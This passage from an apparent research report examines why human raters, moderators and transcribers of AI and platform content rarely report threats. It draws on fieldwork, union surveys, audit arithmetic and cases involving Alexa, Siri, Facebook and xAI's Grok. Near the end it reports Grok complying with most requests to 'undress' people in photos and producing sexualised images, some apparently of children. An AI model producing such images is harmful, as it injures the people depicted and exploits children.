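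Another moderator's supervisor had told her to remove any words that the software highlighted in yellow on a profile. The researchers watched her delete the words without considering their context. She may have missed both jokes and real threats, and her instructions gave her little reason to look for either.

Over time, moderators also reduce long guidelines to a short list of clear violations that they can remember. A reviewer's remit may therefore be narrower in practice than in the contract. If a company updates its guidelines with a paragraph about threats, reviewers may all read it and still not add it to their own lists. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the resulting decisions as "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". Meta had front-line reviewers apply the letter of its rules mainly for the sake of consistency, but these interviews suggest that detailed rules produce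 less consistency when reviewers have only seconds to apply them.

### Where workers' views did reach clients

Some clients ask for workers' opinions. Clickrating, one of the three platforms in the Venezuelan study, let workers comment on a search engine's results, and their comments could be substantial. Because these workers rated a system's output, their task was closer to chatbot rating than image labelling on the other two platforms was. Miceli and Posada recommend this approach to other clients, though comments about search results are still within the task. It doesn't follow that anyone at the search company would have acted on a comment about a dangerous user.

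Alamo also had ways to tell clients about problems. It wrote its largest client's instructions jointly with the client, and managers and team leaders answered workers' questions about them. It also sent clients a monthly report that included problems its teams had met. Some clients insisted on receiving the report but never opened it, while others used it to brief their own managers or investors. A monthly report could help correct a confusing label, but it would be far too slow for an urgent case, such as a man who says he is on his way to his former wife's house.

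The eight AI developers Miceli and Posada interviewed had all bought labels from both platforms and vendors. They agreed that vendors' work was better, and their reasons included that teams stayed together for a whole project and that clients could talk to project managers and use their feedback. But clients heard workers' views only if a manager chose to pass them on.

The informal channels in these studies mostly connect workers with each other. Venezuelan workers used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn colleagues about faulty tasks, recommend well-paid ones and share Spanish guides to instructions written in English. Such a group could help someone who works alone decide whether a message is a real threat. But when a task has a bug that marks correct answers as wrong, members tell each other to avoid it, and the client may not learn about the bug.

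The workers in these studies were willing to challenge their employers about other things. Alamo's staff, for example, had organised to demand fixed salaries and benefits, and won them. Timidity alone therefore does not explain why workers deferred over labels. They shared an interest in better pay, whereas a concern about one client's categories might matter to only a few of them, and only until the next project.

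Some AI developers have let workers decide what the rating categories mean. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers asked people to judge whether a model's replies were helpful and harmless. The researchers let them interpret these words "as they see fit" and did not remove workers who disagreed with the majority. They hoped that a variety of opinions would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked set of ratings. Also in 2022, researchers at DeepMind asked raters about violations of specific rules, such as a ban on threatening statements.

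The Anthropic example shows that a client can give raters wide discretion, and that doing so may even suit its research. That discretion also removes one of the penalties Gonzalo faced, since a rater who sees something the others miss doesn't lose her place for disagreeing, though she still needs somewhere to send an urgent case.

### How often each explanation appears

None of these researchers counted how often a worker noticed something serious and kept quiet, so the fieldwork can't provide the rates missing from the four-step calculation. It can only show how widespread each explanation is across the sites. Deference appears at both annotation companies, on the Venezuelan platforms, and among the Indian moderators, who obeyed a supervisor or a piece of software. Workers who apparently saw no problem were mainly on the Sofia projects. The identity documents at Alamo are the only detailed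 case in which workers raised a concern and managers tried to settle it themselves, though Miceli and Posada describe such filtering as normal there.

This makes deference the best-supported explanation, but researchers can also find deference more easily through interviews than they can find missed problems or blocked reports. Workers who never noticed a threat can't tell a researcher about it, and those who lost their jobs after complaining may no longer be there to interview. A worker who disagrees with the client but complies is still employed and can describe the disagreement. Missed problems and blocked reports could therefore account for a much larger share of silence than these studies suggest.

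The samples are small, and researchers could not choose them at random. Managers controlled access to the annotation companies. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through workers' online groups, whose members are probably better informed and more willing to help each other than people who work alone. Ahmad approached most of the workers through a professional networking site and could not interview anyone from the international platforms. The two studies by Miceli also overlap, so the deference they both found in Buenos Aires counts as only one piece of evidence.

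The sites allow a rough comparison between forms of employment. Alamo's workers had regular salaries, while the Venezuelans were paid by the task and could lose their accounts without warning. Both groups deferred to the client's categories, but Alamo's workers could ask a team leader questions without expecting a ban. This suggests that more secure jobs make workers more willing to ask questions but no less willing to accept the client's answer. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups also differed in country and type of task.

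Outsourcing is harder to separate from narrow tasks, because nearly everyone in these studies had both. The nearest thing to an in-house comparison is *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski and Li, 2026). One researcher spent 12 weeks observing a team building a chatbot for teaching, and interviewed both the developers and the subject experts who took part. But experts who help build a product are in a very different position from someone who reads a stranger's conversation in a queue, even if both evaluate a chatbot's answers.

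### Fieldwork with people who rate chatbots

Research on raters of chatbot output has so far come largely from unions, journalists and the workers themselves. Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) announced a study based on 15 in-depth interviews and a survey of 160 people. The study found that the bad working conditions known from poorer countries are also widespread in the United States. A union has an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the people who answer its survey may be unhappier than most, but a union can also reach workers who wouldn't trust a researcher introduced by their employer.

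Raters' descriptions of their work resemble those from the earlier fieldwork. Trainers at Tasksource, one of the Venezuelan platforms, told workers they had to think like a machine to succeed. An evaluator of AI writing at GlobalLogic, Google's vendor, wrote to the American union CWA, "I am treated like a robot". Another GlobalLogic rater, in the Guardian article that Casilli reproduces, described choosing whichever of two replies better fitted the guidelines, then marking any violations. Her job was to apply the client's judgement, much as Gonzalo's was.

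Clients can also change that judgement mid-project. A vendor in Barcelona employs around 200 people to check the output of Apple's AI features against Apple's guidelines. AppleInsider's *Apple’s AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* recounts a report by Politico that Apple changed the guidelines in March 2025, apparently to please President Trump. Apple and the vendor denied any change of policy. Whatever the motive, raters who learn to defer will apply the new guidelines as readily as the old ones, and may no longer flag something they would have flagged a month earlier.

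The Data Workers' Inquiry lets data workers study their own workplaces. Its organisers train them in research methods, but the workers choose the questions and may present their findings as reports, films or comics. Nineteen workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany carried out one group of studies with their colleagues. Two workers in France made a comic about pretending to be chatbots for Scale AI. A former moderator in Nairobi reported on trauma and silencing among people who moderated for Meta.

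Luciana's *This is Capitalism* (2026) combines her own experience of labelling language data for Apple in Spain with interviews with colleagues. They had protested individually, refused work, gone to court and formed a union. They complained mainly about monotonous work, impossible targets and unequal pay.

Most of the other inquiries are also about working conditions, but the workers may still have seen alarming things in the data. The project sets out to document labour conditions, and confidentiality agreements make it risky to describe what users wrote. But a rater would probably admit most readily to colleagues that they had read a threat and moved on to the next item, so a worker-led inquiry would be a good way to ask about this.

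## Surveys and records of pay, targets and turnover

Fieldworkers talk to a few dozen people at a time, too few to measure how often reviewers stay silent. Surveys can reach more people. Unions and labour rights groups ran most of the recent ones, mainly to document bad working conditions, so the results cover wages and targets much better than they cover reporting.

### Who answered

The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). The interviews took place between August and October 2024, according to Altiorem's summary of the report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Forty-two of the workers were employed by vendors serving Meta, 24 by vendors serving TikTok's owner ByteDance and 17 by vendors serving OpenAI.

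In Colombia, 75 of the 105 workers whom Equidem approached refused to talk, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya, according to *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025). Local organisers and union leaders said that confidentiality agreements had frightened the workers who refused. This explanation is plausible, but it didn't come from those workers, and some of them may have been busy. If fear was the main reason, the most frightened workers are missing from the report. But workers with a grievance had more reason to talk, so the sample may make conditions look worse than they are.

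UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, surveyed 206 moderators around the world and interviewed more than 40 in six countries for *The People Behind the Screens*. The paper gives few details of how UNI found them, though UNI's member unions have long worked with moderators.

The best source on people who rate AI output is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the full report on the American union survey of 160 data workers. The union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks between April and July 2025. The respondents named 28 vendors. The survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, required respondents to have worked with AI data within the past six months, which excluded anyone who had lost such a job earlier and not found another.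 Some of the published figures disagree slightly (the report gives 31% as "nearly a quarter"), so small differences between figures mean little.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Malgwi, Mathenge and colleagues, 2025) has the smallest of these samples, with 81 respondents. Academics, a charity and a moderators' union designed its questionnaire for African data workers around the unions' organising goals.

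### What they asked about speaking up

Researchers could survey reviewers about whether they had seen anything alarming outside their task in the past month, whether they knew where to report it, and what they did. UNI Global Union published no results on any of these questions, nor did AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and the summaries of Equidem's interviews contain none.

The closest figures come from the American survey, in which 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said they escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because of the time limit, and 33% did so every week.

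Many raters, then, can escalate or skip tasks, and do. This is some evidence that they aren't too timid to escalate anything, but the figure combines escalating with skipping, and the tasks are ones they can't finish in time. If a rater passed on the conversation about the man's former wife because it was too long, the vendor's records might look the same as if she had done so because of the threat. Suppose 1,000 raters each pass on three tasks a week for lack of time, and ten of them also pass on one that alarmed them. Without stated reasons, anyone who received all 3,010 tasks would find about one alarming case in every 300.

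Several studies found fear of reprisal without measuring how common it was. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises Equidem's finding that supervisors allegedly faced retaliation for speaking up for workers. This matters because a supervisor is often the first person to receive a report. Meta says it audits its vendors and encourages reviewers to raise concerns, according to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*. It also says vendors are responsible for day-to-day employment conditions, so a reviewer who raised concerns would still depend on the vendor for her job.

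Nearly all of this fear concerns complaints about working conditions or conversations with outsiders. A vendor has less reason to punish someone for reporting a dangerous user, and the client might be grateful, but a reviewer could still fear doing either. UNI Global Union found that vendors often introduce confidentiality agreements during the first training sessions, so new moderators learn what they must keep secret while learning the job. One Kenyan labeller told Equidem that he couldn't share anything, even with his family. Someone who reads the agreement that broadly may also hesitate to contact the client's safety team.

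### How a correct decision counts as an error

To calculate an accuracy score, an auditor judges a sample of decisions again under the same guidelines. The score is the share of those decisions that the auditor agrees with. Agreement means a decision was right only if the guidelines cover the case and the auditor applies them well.

A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, although their guidelines didn't cover the range of AI replies they saw. Suppose an auditor checks 50 decisions a week. One mismatch gives a score of 98% and two give 96%, so the rater can afford only one. If her decisions match the auditor's 97% of the time on average, the chance that she misses the target in a given week is

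1 − 0.97⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.03 × 0.97⁴⁹ ≈ 0.44

By luck alone, someone whose work is exactly good enough fails in almost half of all weeks.

Now suppose that one of the 50 items is a veiled threat that the guidelines don't mention. A policy reviewer with the same target escalates it, correctly, and the auditor, following the guidelines, would have cleared it. The other 49 decisions must now all match, and the chance of missing the target rises to

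1 − 0.97⁴⁹ ≈ 0.78

An escalation raises a reviewer's risk of missing her target only if the auditor checks that decision. If she makes 2,000 decisions a week, the chance of a check is one in 40, and the escalation adds less than one percentage point to her risk. If she handles 160 longer cases a week, the chance is nearly one in three, and the escalation adds about ten points. The score therefore discourages unusual decisions most in slow, careful work, where reviewers have the best chance of noticing something.

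Reporting a threat is less likely to hurt a rater's audit results than a policy reviewer's. A rater can score the chatbot's drafts according to the form's instructions and report the man's threat separately, and her ratings will still match the auditor's. But the auditor checks a policy reviewer's decision to escalate.

An appeal could correct a wrong audit, but appeals take managers' time. A former worker on Outlier, one of the platforms through which Meta hires chat reviewers, had expertise in business and described being marked down by someone who had none. Managers told workers it was "a numbers game" and they should raise their average with more good work. With a target of 97%, a worker needs 33 matching decisions to make up for one mismatch, which takes more than eight hours at 15 minutes per task.

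Moderators at some vendors told UNI Global Union that after a mistake they had to rewatch the same disturbing material until they gave the correct answer. A moderator in Colombia said that the quality standard changed every month, so a decision that was right in May could be an error in June.

Few reviewers could do these calculations themselves. Of the American respondents, 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The reporting threshold in the contract-theory example depends on the reviewer knowing the penalty for a rejected report. If she has to guess, one story about a colleague who lost her place may influence her more than the actual rule.

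### Deadlines and bonuses

The best-known deadlines for chatbot raters are now out of date. In July 2023, Alba (2023) reported in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that some tasks for Bard, then Google's chatbot, had limits as short as three minutes. The topics included medication doses and state laws. Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and they did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness.

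Raters said an automated system flagged them for taking too long, which Google disputed. Google also said that some of the workers who worried about accuracy might have been rating tone or presentation instead. Such a narrow remit is a problem because a rater who knows that an answer about blood pressure medicine is wrong may be working on a task that doesn't ask about accuracy.

The time limits in the 2025 survey were similar. A contractor on Google projects said she did fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. A worker for the vendor Telus said they had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if it was three hours long. At normal speed, that is enough time to watch less than 3% of the video, so the worker would probably miss a threat in it, however willing they were to report one. The worker also said Telus didn't pay for time beyond the limit, so taking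 ten minutes would halve the hourly wage.

Moderators work even faster. Altiorem reports 7 to 12 seconds per case and 700 to 1,000 cases per shift for workers in Colombia and Kenya. These figures can't both describe a typical full shift, because even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only three hours and 20 minutes. Perhaps the shortest limits applied to simple cases, or different workers supplied the two figures. A Tunisian moderator told UNI Global Union that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that moderators watched videos at double or triple speed to meet them.

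Less is known about limits in 2026, but working fast can now also count against a contractor. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that people who check the work of OpenAI's contractors treat very fast completion as one sign that a contractor has used AI. A rater who has to avoid looking too fast may lose less by stopping for a few minutes over a threat.

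Moderators can lose much of their pay if they miss a target that carries a bonus. Some told UNI Global Union that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay, and Equidem found shares of up to about 70%. When a bonus depends on reaching a fixed number of cases, a reviewer who is only just on course to reach it can lose it by stopping to write a report. Suppose the target is 700 cases in eight hours, or one every 41 seconds. Writing a report for ten minutes takes as long as reviewing about 15 cases. A moderator on course for 720 can write the report and still get her bonus, but one on course for 710 would finish on 695 and lose it.

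A vendor could use its own records to check whether bonuses deter reports. If they do, moderators just above the target should send fewer reports than those who are far above it or have already missed it. If all three groups report at the same rate, the bonus is probably not what deters them from reporting.

### From $1.32 to more than $50 an hour

Reported wages for reading text on behalf of AI companies vary widely. In January 2023, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of toxic text to Kenya. According to TIME, the team at the vendor Sama had started about a year before ChatGPT's launch. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* puts their take-home pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour. The workers said they read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama said it expected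 about 70. Over an eight-hour day, that is two or three minutes per passage by the workers' figures and almost seven by Sama's.

| Work | Period | Reported pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama staff labelling text for OpenAI | 2021–2022 | $1.32 to $2 (take-home) | Popular Science |
| Vendor raters for Google's Bard | 2023 | from $14 | Alba |
| US data workers, all types | 2025 | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
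| US data workers, independent contractors | 2025 | $20.50 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Raters of ChatGPT's replies | 2026 | more than $50 | Tech Times UK |

The highest wage in the table is at least 25 times the lowest, but the figures are not strictly comparable. Living costs differ, the Kenyan figure is take-home pay, and the last figure comes from a single reviewer. According to OnLabor (2024), Google's raters earned less than Google's $15-an-hour minimum for vendor staff because a cap on their hours kept them from qualifying for it.

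Nobody has published counts of reports from the ChatGPT raters or Sama's labellers. If low pay were the main cause of silence, the highly paid ChatGPT raters should report far more, but a comparison would be hard to interpret because the two groups' tasks differ. The labellers' whole task was to recognise hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, but they were sorting examples to train a filter, so a correct label was not a report about anyone. The ChatGPT raters fill in a narrow form, mostly judging style and helpfulness, although Cox found that their guide tells them to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns".

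Pay and scope can therefore vary separately, and higher pay could even make reporting more expensive for reviewers. If the vendor doesn't pay for the time, a ten-minute report costs a reviewer $2.50 in lost wages at $15 an hour and more than $8 at $50.

Poorer raters may still feel the loss of earnings more. Among the American respondents, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time. A rater could write a report during an unpaid wait without losing earnings, if the system let her return to the conversation.

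The American survey contains a more useful comparison than the one between Kenya and ChatGPT. Independent contractors earned a median of $20.50 an hour and part-time employees $14.60, but the contractors had fewer legal rights. For instance, they had no right to a minimum wage or overtime, and 56% of them were not paid for training. Contractors should report more than part-timers if pay matters more than security, and less if security matters more. With about 30 contractors and 72 part-timers, however, only a gap of more than about 20 percentage points could be distinguished from chance, so a future survey would need a much larger sample as well as a question about reporting.

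### Short jobs and sudden endings

Respondents to the American survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and 21% had been there for more than three. If the workforce stayed the same size and people left at a constant rate, a median of one year would mean that half of them left every year and only 12.5% stayed for more than three years. The 21% in the survey suggests that many leave quickly while a smaller group stays. Turnover may also be lower than this calculation implies, because an industry that is hiring fast has many new workers even if few leave.

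Short tenure could reduce reporting if reviewers left before they learned what to report and to whom, though experience may not teach them much. At the pace and invented threat rate used earlier, the median respondent, who worked 29 paid hours a week, would see about six serious threats a year. She would learn little from them if nobody told her what happened to the ones she reported. Training could teach more, but 36% of respondents called theirs ineffective, and 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks they weren't trained for.

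A worker can stay in a job for years and still expect to lose it at any moment. About 31% of the respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for breaking "community guidelines", got what looked like an automated reply when asking about it, and returned only because a manager intervened. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes a former moderator in Nairobi who spent months at a time "on the bench", without a stable income or any idea when work would resume.

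A reviewer in this position has good reason to avoid attention. But job insecurity could also lead her to report a threat, if she feared what would happen if the client found out she had read it and kept quiet. Which fear is stronger depends on whether vendors ever punish reviewers for missing threats outside their remit, which vendors can hardly do if nobody checks for missed threats of that kind.

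Complaints can also put other people's jobs at risk. In 2023, the vendor Accenture briefly assigned writers on the Bard project to obscene and graphic prompts. One writer complained to human resources, and the project ended abruptly for the whole American team, while some colleagues in Manila kept working on it, Alba reports. After moderators in Kenya sued Meta, the company moved its African moderation to Ghana, where conditions were even worse, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). Neither case involved a report about a user, but a reviewer who had heard of them might hesitate to raise any problem.

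The closest case to a dismissal for a safety warning also dates from 2023. In May, Ed Stackhouse, a Google rater employed by the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that the pace of review could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He and his colleagues could reach Google only through a comments box on each task. In June, Appen told six raters that it had eliminated their positions "due to business conditions". They filed a complaint with the US labour relations board, which cited his letter and alleged that Appen had fired them for organising. They got their jobs back before the end of the month. The quick reinstatement may have reassured some colleagues, but it followed a legal complaint backed by a union, and most raters don't have union support.

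Cox reported in September 2026 that vendors had dismissed several OpenAI contractors for using AI to do their ratings. Some of OpenAI's projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. One contractor said vendors let people go for this "all the time". Mercor, a vendor that employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. There is no published count of the dismissals, so a turnover rate can't be calculated from them.

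These contractors had broken an explicit rule, so their dismissals aren't evidence that vendors punish reports. But they do suggest another reason why reviewers miss threats, since a contractor who pastes a conversation into a chatbot and copies out the answer may never read the conversation. Another person, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A better reporting channel wouldn't lead people to report problems in conversations they hadn't read. If one rating in ten came from someone who hadn't read the conversation, reviewers as a group would notice at most a tenth fewer problems, so most of the missing reports would still need another explanation.

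The way vendors look for AI use could also make honest contractors more cautious. An internal guide told the people who check ratings not to explain why they suspected someone, because explaining would make AI use easier to hide. This is sensible, but it means raters can't know what looks suspicious. A rater who normally writes two short comments might worry that three polished paragraphs about a threat will look AI-generated.

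### When software takes over the reviewing

Many reviewers expect AI to replace them. In the American survey, 52% believed they were training AI to do other workers' jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to do their own. UNI Global Union argued in 2025 that moderators would remain essential because AI handles context, sarcasm and cultural nuance poorly. As a union federation, it has an interest in that conclusion, and models have improved a great deal since. It also predicted that software would take the easy cases and leave people with the hard ones, and that prediction may hold for longer.

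The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people they assign to content moderation in each official EU language. A series of these reports can show whether human teams shrink as software takes over, but not how many moderators leave, because a platform that replaced every moderator during the year would publish the same headcount as one that kept them all. The requirement also doesn't cover people who rate chatbot replies for quality.

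Automation can narrow what reviewers check as well as remove jobs. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer for Accenture on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team had felt safe because an AI tool couldn't check all 400 of their style guidelines. She said the guidelines were then cut to about 200. A company could shorten a list of safety checks in the same way and record an improvement in accuracy, because neither the software nor its auditors would still apply the dropped checks.

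Software doesn't earn a bonus per item, and for little extra money a company could also have it check every conversation for threats as well as tone. It would still look only for what its instructions covered, unless the company also asked it an open question. Fewer people would notice problems by accident. If software rated four in five of the sampled conversations, human raters would see only a fifth of the threats they see now. The remaining raters would probably get the hardest writing tasks, which aren't necessarily the conversations with somebody in danger.

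## Reports from reviewers who found something outside their task

The surveys didn't cover what reviewers had done about alarming material, but some reviewers have told journalists. The earliest accounts are about voice assistants in 2019, and the latest are about smart glasses in 2026. Most of the journalists were writing about privacy, so they tend to describe at length what a reviewer heard or saw, and to spend only a sentence or two on what the reviewer did about it.

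### A suspected assault on an Alexa recording

Amazon had people transcribe and annotate Alexa recordings to help the assistant understand speech better. One worker in Boston looked for phrases such as "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the musician, according to an extract in Boing Boing's *Amazon stores recordings of Alexa interactions* (2019). Now and then, workers heard something very different, such as a child screaming for help.

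Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* reports that two workers said they had heard what they believed was a sexual assault. Workers sometimes described such recordings in an internal chat room to relieve the stress. Amazon said it had procedures for workers who heard something distressing, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance on such cases, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

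The two reviewers who asked may not have been the two who heard the recording, so the answer they got may have been a general one rather than a decision about that case. Amazon's statement could also be true, since a procedure for distressing recordings might offer the listener a break or counselling but do nothing for the person on the recording.

Amazon could probably have traced the household. The transcribers saw no full name or address, but each recording came with an account number, the user's first name and the device's serial number. There were still reasons to hesitate, since the sounds might have come from a film and the recording might have been weeks old by the time anyone transcribed it. Amazon also said, in a statement quoted by Trusted Reviews, that it annotated only "an extremely small sample" of recordings, so its transcribers would have missed nearly every assault that Alexa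 picked up. Transcribers therefore can't be relied on to find assaults, but that is a poor reason to ignore one they have found.

If the Romanian employees' account is right, both they and Amazon had a narrow remit. Telling the transcribers to report possible crimes would have achieved little while the people who answered their questions believed that Amazon should stay out of such matters. Outsourcing wouldn't explain the answer they received either, if Bloomberg meant literally that Amazon employed the two.

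### A woman in distress and some apparent drug deals

Three months later, the Belgian public broadcaster VRT found people doing similar work for Google. VRT NWS reporters listened to more than a thousand recordings from Google's smart speakers and its Assistant app for *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. One of their sources said he once had to transcribe a recording of a woman who was definitely in distress. He added that there were no clear guidelines for such cases, according to Android Central's *Google employees eavesdrop on your conversations with the Google Assistant*.

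Google had removed user names from the recordings, but VRT's reporters still contacted some of the speakers by using addresses that people had said aloud. A reviewer might sometimes have been able to reach someone in danger the same way. Google had much more information than VRT and could presumably have traced more speakers if it had kept a link between the recordings and the users' accounts.

About 15% of the recordings (153) were apparently made by accident, when nobody meant to speak to the assistant. Reviewers may be most likely to hear an emergency in these recordings, because people who are being attacked don't usually speak to the assistant first. Google also had the least right to keep these recordings. As a company reduces accidental recordings, as it should, its reviewers will have fewer chances to hear someone in trouble.

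Google defended its use of reviewers in a blog post and said it would investigate the source of the leak, according to ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings*. An investigation was reasonable, because the source had given journalists other people's private recordings. But a colleague who read about it would have learned only that reviewers who talk to the press could be investigated, not what to do if they heard a woman in distress.

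The Guardian reported in July 2019 that Apple's contractors graded recordings of people using Siri on whether the user had activated Siri on purpose, whether Siri could be expected to help with the request, and whether the response was appropriate. The contractor who spoke to the newspaper had heard medical consultations, couples having sex and what sounded like drug deals.

If Siri switched on by mistake during a drug deal, a grader could record the accidental activation. That would alert Apple's engineers to the software fault but would not report the drug deal to anyone. The grade would have been the same if the person on the recording had been begging for help, and Apple had no separate procedure for sensitive recordings.

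Apple replied that graders heard only about 1% of Siri activations, most of them a few seconds long, and that the recordings weren't linked to users' Apple IDs. The contractor said the recordings came with the user's location and contact details, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Both statements can be true. A location and phone number would help the police more than an Apple ID would.

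The contractor went to the press because Apple hadn't made clear to users that people might listen to them, according to MacRumors' *Contractors Working on Siri 'Regularly' Hear Recordings of Drug Deals* (2019). Within about a week, Apple announced that contractors would stop listening. This solved the problem the contractor had complained about, but it also removed the people who might have heard a cry for help. They hadn't been much of a safeguard, though, because they had no way to report one.

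### Four reviews of a militia's event page

Facebook's reviewers had a much broader task than Siri's graders, but they still missed a call for armed citizens that hundreds of users had reported to them. A group called the Kenosha Guard used Facebook on 25 August 2020 to invite armed citizens to the streets of Kenosha, Wisconsin, during protests over the police shooting of Jacob Blake, a Black man. That night a 17-year-old with a rifle shot three people, killing two. A jury later acquitted him.

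Users had reported the event at least 455 times, according to an internal report obtained by BuzzFeed News. Four moderators reviewed it and found no violation, and several automated reviews had the same result. One woman reported the event about an hour before the shooting and was told the next morning, around the time she heard the news, that it broke no rules.

Mark Zuckerberg told staff that this was "largely an operational mistake". The policy on dangerous organisations was enforced by a specialised team that knew how to look for "symbolism and innuendo", according to The Verge, but the users' complaints had gone to contractors and other reviewers without that training. Facebook had extended the policy to militias only six days earlier. The arrangement had the same weakness as the escalation-only rules that Meta later described to its Oversight Board, because the specialists could act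 only if someone sent them the page.

This explains why the reviewers might not have recognised the Kenosha Guard as a banned militia. A former Facebook moderator employed by the vendor Cognizant in Phoenix asked BuzzFeed News, "Who is really to say what's a militia and what is not a militia?" But it doesn't explain why they left the threats up. One person wrote on the event page, "I fully plan to kill looters and rioters tonight", which contains no innuendo. A bartender from Illinois reported several comments, some by a man who had repeatedly threatened to kill protesters, and Facebook rejected all her complaints.

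Ordinary reviewers were supposed to recognise death threats, so a narrow assignment can explain only part of the failure. They may have looked at only the event's description and not the comments, but according to the internal report, the description included an instruction to bring weapons.

Zuckerberg also suggested that the specialist team had corrected the mistake on a second review. Facebook removed the group's page the day after the shooting, but the organisers had already deleted the event themselves. The company later apologised for claiming the credit. Sarah Roberts, who had interviewed moderators for *Behind the Screen*, told BuzzFeed News that outsourcing made it easy for Facebook to blame contractors. That criticism seems fair, because the contractors hadn't chosen which team would receive the complaints or how much training they would get.

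It is harder to say whether an earlier removal would have prevented the deaths. Facebook said that the gunman didn't follow the group's page and hadn't responded to the invitation. Residents pointed out that anyone could read the event without doing either.

The internal report proposed that a sudden rise in complaints should trigger an investigation. A threshold of 100 complaints would have picked out this event and no other that day. It drew 455 complaints, 66% of all those about events, while the event with the next highest number drew 18. Even if three quarters of the 455 came after ten in the evening, more than 100 would have come before then. But the alarm would have helped only if it had alerted the specialists, because a fifth reviewer with the same training might well have cleared the page again.

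### What Grok's tutors flagged

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, employs people it calls AI tutors to label the output of its chatbot Grok. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that some of these workers had come across user requests for sexual material involving children. The reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former employees, 12 of whom described explicit material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). In some cases Grok had produced what the user asked for.

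Unlike Siri's graders, these workers had instructions for what they found. They had to flag illegal material in an internal system that would quarantine it so that Grok didn't learn from it. Later they also had to tell their managers, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025). To protect a child, someone would also have to find out who made the request and whether the pictures showed a real person, and then alert the authorities.

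In the United States, companies send such reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to the police. The centre received no reports from xAI for 2024, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported AI-generated material, according to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. This suggests that xAI was slow to set up its reporting to NCMEC. It doesn't prove that anyone ignored the tutors' flags, since the workers spoke to Business Insider in 2025 and may have been describing events after 2024.

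The number of reports then rose quickly. In a letter to Senator Grassley, Fernández (2026), who handles xAI's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that the company had sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026. That is an increase from about 370 a day to more than 1,100. The rise could reflect better detection or more abuse. The letter doesn't break the totals down by source, so we can't tell how many of these reports began with the tutors.

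NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked details the police needed. The company added details and resubmitted its reports for 28,255 users. Its newer reports include the user's name, email address and phone number when it has them. Even if a tutor had correctly flagged an illegal request at once, the police could therefore have received a report that was little use to them.

The tutors' instructions about adults were much looser. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI at first advised people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but that this had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator said they were told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. From the spring of 2025, this person often saw users ask Grok to "undress" someone in a photo, and estimated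 that it complied about 90% of the time.

This is only one worker's estimate, but that worker saw the requests more than six months before they became a public scandal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the turn of the year, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. For a tutor whose task was to label such pictures, each one was a routine item. With a form that recorded what was in a picture, xAI could have counted the undressed women accurately without anyone asking whether they had consented.

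Safety staff at Musk's social network X, which later added Grok's image editing, repeatedly warned managers that users could make illegal images of children or celebrities. They also struggled to find out which team to contact at xAI, Musk's AI company. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people. Neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions, but Musk said publicly that he wasn't aware of any naked underage images made by Grok.

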